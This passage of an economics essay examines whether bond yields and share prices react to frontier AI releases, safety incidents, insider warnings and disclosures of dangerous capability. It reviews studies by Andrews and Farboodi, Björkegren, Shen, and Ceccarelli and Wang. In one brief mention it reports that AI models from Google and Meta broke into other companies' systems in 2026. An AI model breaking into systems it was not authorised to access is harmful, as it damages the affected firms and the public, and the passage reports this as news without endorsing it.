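But a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ. For a better test, Andrews and Farboodi rank the releases by the change in yield and by the change in the forecast, and measure how closely the two rankings agree. The rank correlation, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if they matched perfectly, is 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. The larger the shift towards early AI, the more yields tended to fall. The p-value, corrected for testing many bonds, is 0.003.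 But over 30 days on either side of each release, the correlations shrink to between −0.08 and 0.25, and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. They look at another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones. This is thin support, because the averages come almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023, only two of which were slower. By the autumn of 2023 the probability was already above 95 percent and could hardly rise further.

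### Other possible causes

With so few releases, a single market shock could produce the whole result. The obvious candidate is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Andrews and Farboodi reran the analysis without each release date, then without every possible pair and group of three. Yields still fell around the faster releases every time, and by a similar amount when only one date was missing. Without certain pairs or groups of three, the fall was no longer statistically significant.

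The fall in yields around faster releases remained significant for longer maturities when the regression also included measures of surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news.

AI companies might time their releases around events that move bond yields anyway. Some releases were suspiciously close to other scheduled events. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference in 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 4 on the last day of Microsoft's in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the permutation test with placebo dates from six other calendars: Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, auctions of long-term government bonds, and the publication dates of inflation, employment and retail-sales figures. If yields fell around AI releases only because the releases tended to coincide with Federal Reserve meetings, for example,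 yields should fall just as much around the meetings. None of the six calendars showed an equally large fall at long maturities. Some of the lists are short, though. There were fewer conference dates (18) than releases, so the placebo draws from that list differ only in which dates count as faster or slower.

The 2025 working paper covered releases only through 2024. When Andrews and Farboodi analyse 2025 separately, yields again fall around the nine faster releases, although the estimate is imprecise. This may be the most reassuring check, because a pattern that came only from searching through the earlier data would not be expected to continue. Around the slower releases, yields fall in some periods and rise in others.

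Corporate bond yields also fell around the faster releases, so the decline was not confined to government debt. Trading in Treasury bonds was no heavier than usual. The overall stock market moved little, although Borri and colleagues found large differences between groups of shares.

### What a falling yield means

Bond yields fell after the model releases, which means that bond prices rose. MIT Sloan's article about the study mistakenly reports that prices fell, and people often make this error.

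In Andrews and Farboodi's model, fear of extinction raises bond yields, so a fall in yields points to less fear of extinction, less hope of extreme abundance, or lower expected growth. The Blockworks newsletter *The Breakdown* reports the prices correctly but describes Andrews and Farboodi as suggesting that lower yields could mean higher odds of an AI apocalypse. That interpretation would make sense only for a disaster that people survive.

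At long maturities, Treasury bonds gained more than TIPS bonds, and the difference is marginally significant from nine years onwards. If investors had only changed their minds about extreme outcomes, a Treasury bond and a TIPS bond that pay out on the same date would have gained the same percentage, since both become worthless in the same scenarios. Investors must therefore have changed their minds about something else too, and may have lowered their expectations of long-term inflation.

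### How large the change in beliefs would have to be

To put numbers on these possibilities, Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates, which are the interest rates that current bond prices imply for loans starting in the future. They look at loans that start in ten years and last for n years, and assume that AI will have begun to affect long-run growth by then. In their model, the forward rate f is approximately

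f = ρ + γμ + δ − ½γ²nσ² + other factors

The symbols ρ, γ and δ mean the same as in the earlier interest-rate formula. Expected long-run growth is μ, and σ measures how unsure investors are about that growth rate. The uncertainty term contains n because an error about the growth rate compounds every year. An error of one percentage point makes a consumption forecast wrong by roughly 1 percent after one year and 10 percent after ten.

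Andrews and Farboodi calculate how much f changed around releases, subtract its average change over all dates, and plot the result against n. If releases made investors less sure about growth, the line should slope downwards. It was almost flat, so uncertainty about growth seems to explain little of the change. But relative to its average change, f fell by 0.098 percentage points across the whole line, a larger fall than in nearly 99 percent of the placebo draws.

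That leaves γμ + δ, which must have fallen by 0.098 points. If only expected growth changed and γ is 2, each release lowered it by 0.049 percentage points a year (0.098 / 2). If only δ changed, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Any mixture of the two is also possible.

Each of these changes is small, but over 30 releases they add up to 1.47 points of yearly growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk. For the risk to fall by 2.93 points, investors must have started with a yearly risk of at least 2.93 percent, unless news between releases pushed it up again. A yearly risk that high compounds to almost 60 percent over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought the risk was that high when ChatGPT came out, or that the release of GPT-4 and its successors reassured them.

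Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and consider the model's assumptions implausible. For example, the model assumes that AI's effect on growth is independent of when any extreme outcome occurs, although a more powerful AI would presumably affect both. The estimate per release has also shrunk, perhaps partly because the method changed. According to Björkegren, the 2025 version implied that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by a total of 3 percentage points across about half as many releases.

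### Open-weight models

Almost all the models in the original study were closed. Björkegren wanted to know what happened around the release of open-weight models, and expanded the list to 47 releases up to August 2025, of which 23 were open and 24 closed. The open ones came mainly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma series. The table shows the estimated change in yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, relative to the trend over the whole period:

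| Bond | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-year Treasury | −9.8 | −4.5 | 5.3 |
| 10-year Treasury | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30-year Treasury | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |
| 30-year TIPS | −9.6 | +6.8 | 16.4 |
| Corporate bonds, over 15 years | −14.6 | +16.2 | 30.8 |

The difference between open and closed models is the strongest result, with p-values below 0.01 for 10- and 30-year Treasury bonds. The evidence that yields rise around open model releases is weaker, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.07, and the rise is often indistinguishable from normal variation when Björkegren uses medians or shorter windows. His standard errors are also slightly too small. When he tested the method on random dates, his 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 91 to 92 percent of the time.

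Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren split the releases by the model's score on Arena, by its distance from the best model available, and by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier or later. He also compared Chinese open models with other open models. None of these splits consistently separated the releases that raised yields from those that lowered them. The Metaculus result is awkward for Andrews and Farboodi, because the same kind of split worked well in their list of closed models. In Björkegren's estimates, shifts towards earlier dates go with lower yields for closed models and slightly higher yields for open ones, but the estimates are far too imprecise to confirm this pattern.

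The whole comparison calls for caution because release windows can overlap almost entirely. OpenAI's o1, a closed model, is listed for December 5, 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.3, an open one, for December 6, so their windows share 30 of 31 trading days. The regression can separate their effects only with data from other releases and under the assumption that all models of the same kind have the same effect.

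In a smaller extension, Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own 30. Yields still fell around the faster releases, though less significantly. The two studies' results are compatible, because open models make up about half of Björkegren's list and less than a third of Andrews and Farboodi's.

If the difference is real, investors care about more than the pace of AI progress, since open and closed models use much the same technology. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead a wider range of companies to invest in AI. Large technology companies can pay for much of their investment from profits, but smaller companies would have to borrow, which would push up interest rates. He also suggests that release dates may happen to coincide with other market movements that differ between open and closed models.

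### Good news that lowers yields

Several economists have proposed explanations for how yields could fall even though investors have become more optimistic about growth. They disagree about who buys the bonds and why those buyers want more.

In Caleb Maresca's model, AI enriches the owners of risky assets, while bond buyers save more because they expect to lose income from work. According to the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution, the equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds, grows from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. This would help explain why share indices stood still, because investors could expect higher profits but value each dollar of future profit less. The model fits the bond estimates less well. Maresca finds only a muted effect on yields at every maturity, whereas Björkegren calculates that the estimates in the 2025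 version add up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points over two years of releases.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, concentrates on the savings of the rich. AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it as they become wealthier. In the long run, the real interest rate in the model is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the wealth of capital owners and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 6 percent and θW rises from 0.5 to 1, the interest rate falls from 4 to 3 percent. Unlike in Maresca's model, workers' wages rise too, so yields can fall without anyone expecting to become poorer.

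The January 2026 version of Caballero's paper emphasised that rising wealth lowers the return investors require. In the July revision, optimism sets off an investment boom before the economy reaches its new long-run state, and interest rates rise while the boom lasts. News that such a boom was under way should therefore raise real yields on short-term bonds and lower them only for distant years. This fits Andrews and Farboodi's data less well, because TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the faster releases.

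The third explanation is that AI makes the US government a safer borrower. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that tax revenue grows with the economy, while much government spending does not. Budget forecasters in Congress estimate that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions and health care. Faster growth would raise revenue more than spending, leaving more money to pay bondholders.

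They calculate that 0.1 points of extra growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, and lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points. (Later in the article they use 101 basis points for this scenario.) At 70 basis points, just 0.013 points of extra growth would be enough to explain a fall of 9 basis points around a release. The fiscal explanation therefore requires much smaller changes in beliefs than the simple model does. But it assumes that Congress won't give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

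Lustig, Kung and Paron find support in three other market measures. Around the releases, expected inflation fell, investors demanded less extra yield for holding long-term bonds, and they paid slightly more for the convenience of owning Treasury bonds. But in Andrews and Farboodi's data, the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved, when it should have fallen. They have this price only for five-year contracts, though five-year bond yields did fall. If the government had become safer than companies, the gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened around good news. Instead, it narrowed slightly around good news and widened around the slower releases.

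For any of the three explanations to hold, its downward effect on yields must outweigh the upward pressure from borrowing for data centres. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) traces that pressure to the extra long-term debt that investors must absorb. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes part of that year's higher Treasury yields to such borrowing. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) is more doubtful, because investors have begun to demand higher yields from the big technology companies, making their bonds a poorer substitute for government debt. Borrowing could still raise yields gradually over the year even if they dip around each release. Good news can also lead a firm that expects a much better model next year to postpone an investment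 it can't undo, and until then it needs less money.

### Why the bond data cannot settle it

Every explanation predicts that yields fall, so a fall alone cannot show which is right. To choose between them, researchers would need to know whether investors became more or less optimistic about growth around each release, and nobody surveys investors that often. The other predictions are also hard to check. Maresca's equity premium is an expected return, which no one can measure over six weeks. Figures on how much the wealthy save come out too slowly to link to a particular model. Default insurance can test only part of the fiscal explanation, because a government that can print its own currency may let inflation reduce its debts instead of defaulting.

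A release could also lower yields in more than one way. It might reassure investors about government debt and make workers worry about their wages, and 30 dates are too few to separate the two effects.

Björkegren's finding that yields rose around open-weight releases may be the most useful clue, because none of the three explanations was designed for it. Maresca's explanation could perhaps account for it if open models spread the gains from AI more widely, so that buyers of safe bonds expect to share in them. The fiscal explanation would require that open models reduce tax revenue, for instance by providing cheap services instead of taxable profits. Neither idea is absurd, but it would be sensible to check whether yields also rise around open-weight releases after August 2025, when Björkegren's list ends, before building on either.

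## Whether safety incidents and warnings move prices

The release of a new model is news about profits, growth and danger at once, which is one reason falling bond yields are hard to interpret. A safety incident or an insider's warning is mostly news about danger, so it should be a more direct test of whether investors care about harm from AI systems. Some researchers compare the average returns of shares that respond differently to news about AI risk, and others measure returns around particular incidents.

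### News about AI risk and average returns

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) starts with 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that contain at least one term for AI and one for risk. Shen uses a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same articles, to identify 18 topics, and keeps the 14 whose leading articles discuss harm from AI often enough. Shen then compares each topic's most common words with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that divides AI risks into seven domains.

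Only four domains match any topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. For each, Shen measures how much unexpected news appears every day and how strongly each firm's shares move with it. Every month, Shen sorts the shares into fifths by this sensitivity and records their returns in the next month.

Misinformation is the only domain with a clear result. The fifth of stocks whose returns move most positively with misinformation news beat the lowest fifth by 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month, after adjustment for common patterns in share returns. In regressions that include all four domains, misinformation has a significant price of risk in all 30 versions, while the other three never do.

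But the factor is only loosely about misinformation. It comes from a single topic that covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms, and most of its peaks coincide with policy news such as the passage of the EU AI Act or a White House order on AI. Shen therefore treats a rise in the factor as good news, because it tends to mean the rules for AI are becoming clearer. Investors want extra return for holding shares that gain from clearer rules, because those shares lose value when the rules become less clear.

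Shen settled on this policy interpretation after seeing the results, and the sign of the effect depends on it. If more misinformation news were bad for investors, the shares that rise with it would act as insurance and should earn lower returns, like the AI shares in Chen's model. The policy interpretation has some independent support from a different researcher, Kris Shen, who measures firms' exposure from their conference calls in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025) and also concludes that uncertainty about AI regulation raises the returns investors require.

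The evidence from sorting shares is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Before adjustment, the gap was 0.43 percent a month and not statistically significant. Of Shen's 75 adjusted versions, 24 were significant at the 10 percent level and only 10 at 5 percent.

The sensitivities also fade almost entirely within a month. The average betas of the top and bottom fifths differ by 0.0915 at the time of sorting, but by only 0.0044 in the following month. The top fifth earned its higher return in that following month, when its shares responded to the news almost exactly as the bottom fifth's did. The extra return therefore seems unlikely to be compensation for risk.

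The price of risk was about as large before ChatGPT's release as over the whole period. Shen takes this as evidence that the recent surge in AI coverage did not create the result. But AI-risk articles rose from 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, and one would expect investors to have cared less about the subject when it was obscure.

Shen could not construct a usable factor for system safety, the domain closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, because none of the topics matched the domain's definition closely enough. The sample included articles on system failures and human extinction, but they were not distinctive enough to form their own topic. Shen had predicted that this domain would matter little because most technical failures so far have affected particular systems and users. The study could not test that prediction, so it provides no evidence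 on whether investors price the risk of unsafe AI systems.

### Measuring shocks without a direction

An incident at one AI company could lower its share price and raise its rivals', leaving the average return near zero. Common volatility measures the size of price changes and ignores their direction, so gains and losses don't cancel out. The researcher removes the part of each return that the wider market explains, then divides the rest by its usual standard deviation. Suppose the results for five AI companies on one day are −3, +2, −2.5, +3 and +0.5. Their average is zero, but the average of their squares is 5.7, compared with about 1 on an ordinary day, so something important has happened to AI companies as a group.

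When researchers applied this method to AI companies' shares, the largest shocks coincided with acquisitions, product launches and regulatory changes, which are mostly business news. A large shock means investors learned something important, but the cause could be a profitable product as easily as a dangerous one, so common volatility is a poor measure of AI safety risk.

Indexes of AI news have a similar limitation. Polat, Cepni and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Revolution and Crash Risks in Technology Stocks* that such indexes help predict crash risk in technology shares, mainly in normal and high-risk markets. They attribute this to investors' attention and fear of missing out, so the finding would be about speculation.

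### Returns around AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. On average the failures reduced the companies' value, and the losses were larger for small firms and in more recent years. Inaccurate output cost shareholders the most, followed by safety failures, privacy breaches and unfair treatment.

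The order makes more sense if investors are estimating lost business, because customers who get wrong answers will leave, while people whom an algorithm treats unfairly are often not customers. If losses depended on how badly people were hurt, one would expect safety failures to come first. The difference between small and large firms also fits the lost-business explanation, since a failure that costs $50 million takes 10 percent off a company worth $500 million and 0.01 percent off one worth $500 billion.

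Investors may also have expected some of these failures. Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Such a disclosure could lead investors to price in part of the expected loss before the incident happens.

*What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) supports this explanation. It reports that firms that disclose more AI risks have more volatile shares, and that option prices imply investors expect the volatility to continue. But these firms may differ in other ways. For example, large companies have more lawyers to write warnings, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that large companies lose a smaller percentage anyway.

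In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report a far larger estimate, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04 percent for five American financial firms. They also report a three-day loss of 0.13 percent for the financial industry as a whole.

The first figure is very hard to believe as an effect of AI incidents. For a bank worth $50 billion, it would mean investors expected the incident to cost about $10.5 billion. The highest fine under the EU AI Act is 7 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.4 billion if the bank had annual revenue of $20 billion. Event studies of cyberattacks usually find average losses of around 1 percent. With only five firms, a banking crisis or a bad earnings report at one or two of them can account for most of the average. Durongkadej and colleagues also find that the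 firms with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than other firms, so their shares may have been falling for other reasons.

All of these event studies cover only part of the harm that AI systems cause. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from public databases, and in 6,771 of them no organisation responsible for the system files reports with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which does not file, is linked to more incidents than any company that does, except Alphabet. The databases also rely on media coverage, so they miss failures that journalists did not report.

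### Firms with poor social-risk ratings

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, argue that investors started pricing the risk of AI failures before many had happened. They study the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, leaving out technology firms and sorting the rest by ESG rating, a score for how well a firm manages environmental, social and governance risks. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9 percent, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1.0 percent.

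The difference comes mainly from the social part of the rating, especially scores for privacy and data security, and it is larger for firms that are more exposed to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang explain it with a model in which a firm's value is

V = (π − pL) / (r + λ)

Here π is yearly profit without an accident, p is the yearly chance of an accident, L is the expected loss if one happens, r is the usual required return, and λ is the extra return investors want for bearing the risk. p rises with the use of AI, and it rises faster the worse the firm manages social risks.

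If a firm earns $5 a share each year and investors require a 5 percent return, its share is worth $100. A 2 percent yearly chance of losing $5 reduces expected profit to $4.90 and the share price to $98. If investors also want an extra 0.1 percentage points of return, the price falls to about $96. Ceccarelli and Wang believe that most of the price effect came from the extra return investors required, since analysts did not change their earnings forecasts differently for well-rated and badly rated firms. Options that protect against a large fall also became relatively more expensive for badly rated firms. Both checks are sensible, although analysts may leave rare accidents out of their forecasts.

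The later returns fit the theory less well than Ceccarelli and Wang suggest. From January 2023 to December 2024, the worst-rated firms with high AI exposure beat the best-rated ones by about 55 percent, which they consider consistent with compensation for risk. But if a higher λ caused the whole 4-point gap in the example, later buyers would earn only about 0.2 extra percentage points a year. The actual difference in returns was roughly 25 percent a year, more than a hundred times as much, and even a much larger initial gap among AI-exposed firms could not explain it. Most of that gain must have come from unexpected good news or luck.

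The initial result has the same weakness as the ChatGPT study by Eisfeldt and colleagues, because it relies on one two-week period that began with important news about interest rates. Ceccarelli and Wang therefore also look at the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. News reports at the time linked the dismissal to disagreements about safety, and the dismissal revealed nothing new about what AI could do. Badly rated firms again did worse than well-rated ones, mainly among firms highly exposed to AI. This is the study's best evidence that investors connect AI safety with the value of ordinary firms, but the dismissal also made customers wonder whether OpenAI would survive as a supplier, and Altman returned within days.

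### A wrong answer, a resignation and a warning

A price change may have little to do with the harm an incident causes. In February 2023, Google's promotional material for its chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about which telescope had first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8 percent on February 8, reducing its market value by about $100 billion, while the S&P 500 fell about 1 percent. The mistake didn't harm anyone who asked about planets, but the AI Incident Database's *Google shareholders* page lists the company's investors as a harmed party.

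Microsoft had presented a version of Bing based on OpenAI's technology the day before, so investors were already wondering whether Google would lose its hold on search. The error suggested that Google was behind. This is displacement risk, with Google as the company that might be displaced. The error's effect on the return can't be separated from the effects of Microsoft's launch or disappointment with Google's own presentation that day.

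In September 2026, news reports described AI models from Google and Meta breaking into other companies' systems. These events were much more serious for safety, but an event study would have trouble measuring their cost. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percent a day, its shares must lose about 3.9 percent more than expected, or almost $120 billion, before a one-day test reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. That is far more than most conceivable damages. Researchers could therefore learn almost nothing from an insignificant return about whether investors had taken the incident seriously.

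Anthropic had no listed shares when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company that month, so anyone measuring the effect has to rely on its investors' shares or on the contracts tied to its future listing.

Anthropic was publicly traded by the time of the next prominent warning. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Axios reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article appeared at 5:45 a.m. New York time on November 24, before trading opened. About an hour after the opening, Anthropic's shares had fallen below their IPO price, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia and other AI stocks fall* (2026).

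The timing looks ideal for an event study, but the surrounding days were chaotic:

| Date in November 2026 | Other news | Share prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had resigned the week before | Nvidia −4.1%, S&P 500 −1.9% |
| 20 | Sell-off continued after Anthropic's listing | Nvidia −14%, Anthropic down |
| 23 | Huang returned to Nvidia | AI shares jumped |
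| 24 | Axios published its report | S&P 500 −0.65%, Nasdaq 100 −1.57%, Dow Jones +0.22% |

The figures for November 16 come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). Reuters' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026) attributed that day's fall to Huang's resignation. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent between October 6 and November 20, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). The index changes for November 24 come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026).

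That day's prices do not allow a clean estimate of the article's effect. Anthropic had traded for at most three days before the article, which is too short a period to estimate how its shares normally move. Nvidia has a long price history, but its shares were so volatile at the time that even a large fall would have been unremarkable. CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) attributed the losses to lingering doubts about the AI boom and said they reversed part of Monday's gains.

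Even if the article did contribute, investors may not have been worried about public safety. 24/7 Wall St. points out that a model held back for safety reasons earns no revenue, and that investors in data centres and chips are counting on new models arriving on schedule. *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026) reports that much of the rest of Wall Street rose on November 24. If investors had seen the warning as news of a danger to everyone, banks and supermarkets should have lost value too. Good news about consumer confidence may have hidden a small effect of this kind, but the pattern looks much more like doubt about AI companies' profits.

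### Disclosures of dangerous capability

A company can also reveal that a system could do great harm before the system has done any. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and which finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest banks about the model. The governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

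Yet CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained on April 7, the day of the announcement, after falling when news of the model leaked in March. Those returns may also reflect competition from the model and the two companies' early access to it, so they don't reliably measure how much investors feared attacks. Partners also knew what the model could do before April 7. They were already using it in March, when the number of software flaws they disclosed nearly doubled.

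Mosk's data can be used to check whether the danger materialised. He compares large American technology firms that received early access with Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers had previously exploited 1.4 percent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change.

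Investors who expected the partners to benefit therefore seem to have been right, at least about the partners' own software. But Mosk studied a restricted release, so his results do not show what would have happened if Anthropic had let everyone use the model. They also concern flaws for which companies published fixes, and customers may not have installed them. Calm share prices at companies with privileged access are weak evidence that investors thought the capability was harmless to everyone else.

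Comparing firms with and without access would make a better event study than looking at returns on security shares alone. If the partners gained relative to similar firms that Anthropic left out, the difference would estimate the value of access. A fall common to both groups would be closer to a measure of expected harm. Cyber catastrophe bonds would measure that harm more directly, because their holders lose money when insured losses from attacks pass a certain level, regardless of which security company benefits.

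Cryptocurrencies are also unusually exposed to AI capabilities in cryptography, because ownership of a coin depends on digital signatures that nobody else can forge. The cryptography findings of late 2026 therefore bear on these assets far more directly than on software company shares. A fall in a coin's price could reflect theft that investors expect before users adopt stronger signatures. But cryptocurrencies often move with technology shares and with each other, so a useful test would have to compare coins that rely on a vulnerable method with coins that do not, over the same hours.

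### Why large harms may barely move a share price

A company's share price falls after an incident only by the part of the harm that its shareholders are expected to pay for. If H is the total harm in dollars, s is the share of it that comes back to the company and V is the company's value, the fall is

sH / V

Some invented cases show how much s and V matter:

| Total harm (H) | Share borne by the company (s) | Company's value (V) | Fall in share price |
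| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 100% | $10 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | 5% | $3 trillion | 0.02% |
| $1 trillion | 5% | $3 trillion | 1.7% |

In the last case, even an incident that did a trillion dollars of damage would lower prices too little for a one-day test to detect.

Allmendinger and colleagues describe two incidents involving Alphabet in November 2024. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. The student might sue or put other customers off the product. It is much harder to see how the damage to press freedom in Turkey would reduce Alphabet's profits. When a harm falls on a whole society, no single victim can easily hold the company to account.

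Some economists argue that a company eventually bears the cost of the harm it does to others. If so, s is close to 100 percent in the long run, and the share price should fall on the day of the incident because investors anticipate the later costs. This may be true of a carmaker whose cars keep crashing, but it is much less convincing when the victims are scattered or cannot prove which system harmed them. Song and colleagues' ranking of AI failures also suggests that investors expect fairness and privacy failures to keep costing the company little.

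Governments can change s, the share of the harm that companies have to pay for. Under the EU AI Act, a company with revenue of $400 billion could face a fine of up to $28 billion for prohibited uses of AI, which is still less than 1 percent of a $3 trillion company's value. News about regulation affects s for many companies at once, which is a reason to take the policy interpretation of Shen's misinformation factor seriously, despite the weaknesses of the estimate.

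Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested, even if the company cannot compensate its victims. If a developer worth $50 billion had a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss would be at most 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million.

Now suppose the company created that 1 percent chance by skipping a safety test, and that the earlier release added 2 percent to its value by raising expected profits. The share price would rise by about 1 percent on balance. An investor who looked only at the price would conclude that the decision was good, although it imposed an expected cost of $100 billion on everyone else.

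An accident at one company does little harm to an investor who owns shares in hundreds. The expected cost of the accident should still lower that company's share price, but Shen notes that investors should not earn extra return for a risk they can diversify away. Ceccarelli and Wang's model does include such a premium for accidents at individual firms. For this premium to exist, many investors would have to own shares in only a few companies, or accidents would have to happen at many firms at once, for example because they all relied on the same faulty model.

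A diversified investor may also own shares in the companies that an AI model harms. If a model breaks into a hospital chain's computers, an index fund that holds both the developer and the hospital chain bears part of the hospital chain's loss. That loss appears in the hospital chain's share price, while the developer's share price reflects only what the developer will have to pay. If the victim is a public hospital, the loss doesn't appear in any share price.

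## Whether prices help forecast AI capability

Even if share prices are a poor guide to harm from AI, they might still help people predict what AI systems will be able to do. Investors have money at stake, and some pay for information the public doesn't have. A government preparing for AI-assisted hacking, for example, would value a few weeks' notice of a much better model.

A price helps forecast AI capability only if it moves before the capability is public. People must also know in advance which direction indicates faster progress, because a forecaster can't use a fall that could mean either faster or slower progress. And the price must add information to benchmarks and ordinary forecasts, which are free and easier to interpret.

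### Yields before a release

The best evidence that prices move early comes from the bond market. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a typical release. But this pattern appears only after one lines up the data by release date, which outsiders rarely know in advance. In 2025 the four developers released models so often that on about two-thirds of trading days, the next release came within 15 trading days. A forecaster who saw yields dip and guessed that a new model was coming would usually have been right, but could have made the same guess without looking at yields.

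Knowing how good the next model will be is more useful. Changes in ten-year TIPS yields and Metaculus forecasts have a rank correlation of 0.61, but these changes are measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. The correlation therefore shows that bond investors and forecasters agreed about which releases mattered, but not who noticed first. They may all have reacted to the same news on the same day.

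Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus to react more slowly than financial markets because it isn't a betting market. If so, yields would move before the forecast does. One could test this by comparing the change in yields before each release with the change in the forecast afterwards. If forecasters were merely slow, one might also expect the correlation to persist when they have more time, but over 30 days on either side of the release it is no longer distinguishable from zero. This result gives little support to the idea that yields move first, though it doesn't rule it out, because the longer window also contains more unrelated news.

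The direction of a price move is harder to interpret. Yields fell around closed models but rose around open-weight ones in Björkegren's estimates, so a forecaster would need to know which kind of model was coming to interpret a move. Share prices are ambiguous too, since Nvidia's fell 17 percent after DeepSeek released R1, a large advance in how much AI a dollar could buy.

### How little one price change reveals

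Suppose a forecaster somehow knew both the right dates and the right direction. Ordinary market noise would still drown out most of the signal.

Assume that a yield's daily changes have a standard deviation of 6 basis points. Over 30 trading days the standard deviation is 6 × √30, or about 33 basis points. Assume also that good news about AI lowers the yield by 10 basis points on average, and that without such news the average change is zero. If changes follow a normal distribution, seeing the yield fall by x multiplies the odds of good news by

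exp((xm − ½m²) / σ²)

where m is the average fall after good news and σ² is the variance over the whole window (36 × 30 = 1,080). When x and m are both 10, the result is exp(50 / 1,080), or about 1.05. The odds rise by only 5 percent, because a fall of 10 basis points is almost as common in a month without AI news. A forecaster who thought good news was 50 percent likely should now think it 51 percent likely.

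Even a fall of 50 basis points would raise the probability only to 60 percent. If good news lowered yields by 20 basis points on average, close to Björkegren's estimate for closed models, a fall of 20 basis points would raise it to about 55 percent. Nvidia's share price is no more informative. If its daily standard deviation is 3 percent and good news adds 5 percent on average, a 5 percent gain over 30 days raises the odds by about 5 percent.

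Researchers can partly overcome this noise by averaging. If yields fell by an average of 10 basis points over thirty separate windows, the odds that releases lower yields by that much, rather than not at all, would roughly quadruple. So Andrews and Farboodi could be right about the average release even if their result is almost useless for predicting the next one.

### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent, the Nasdaq index 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 11.6 percent. Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value, according to Bomey. Anyone using its share price to gauge AI progress would have concluded that progress had stalled.

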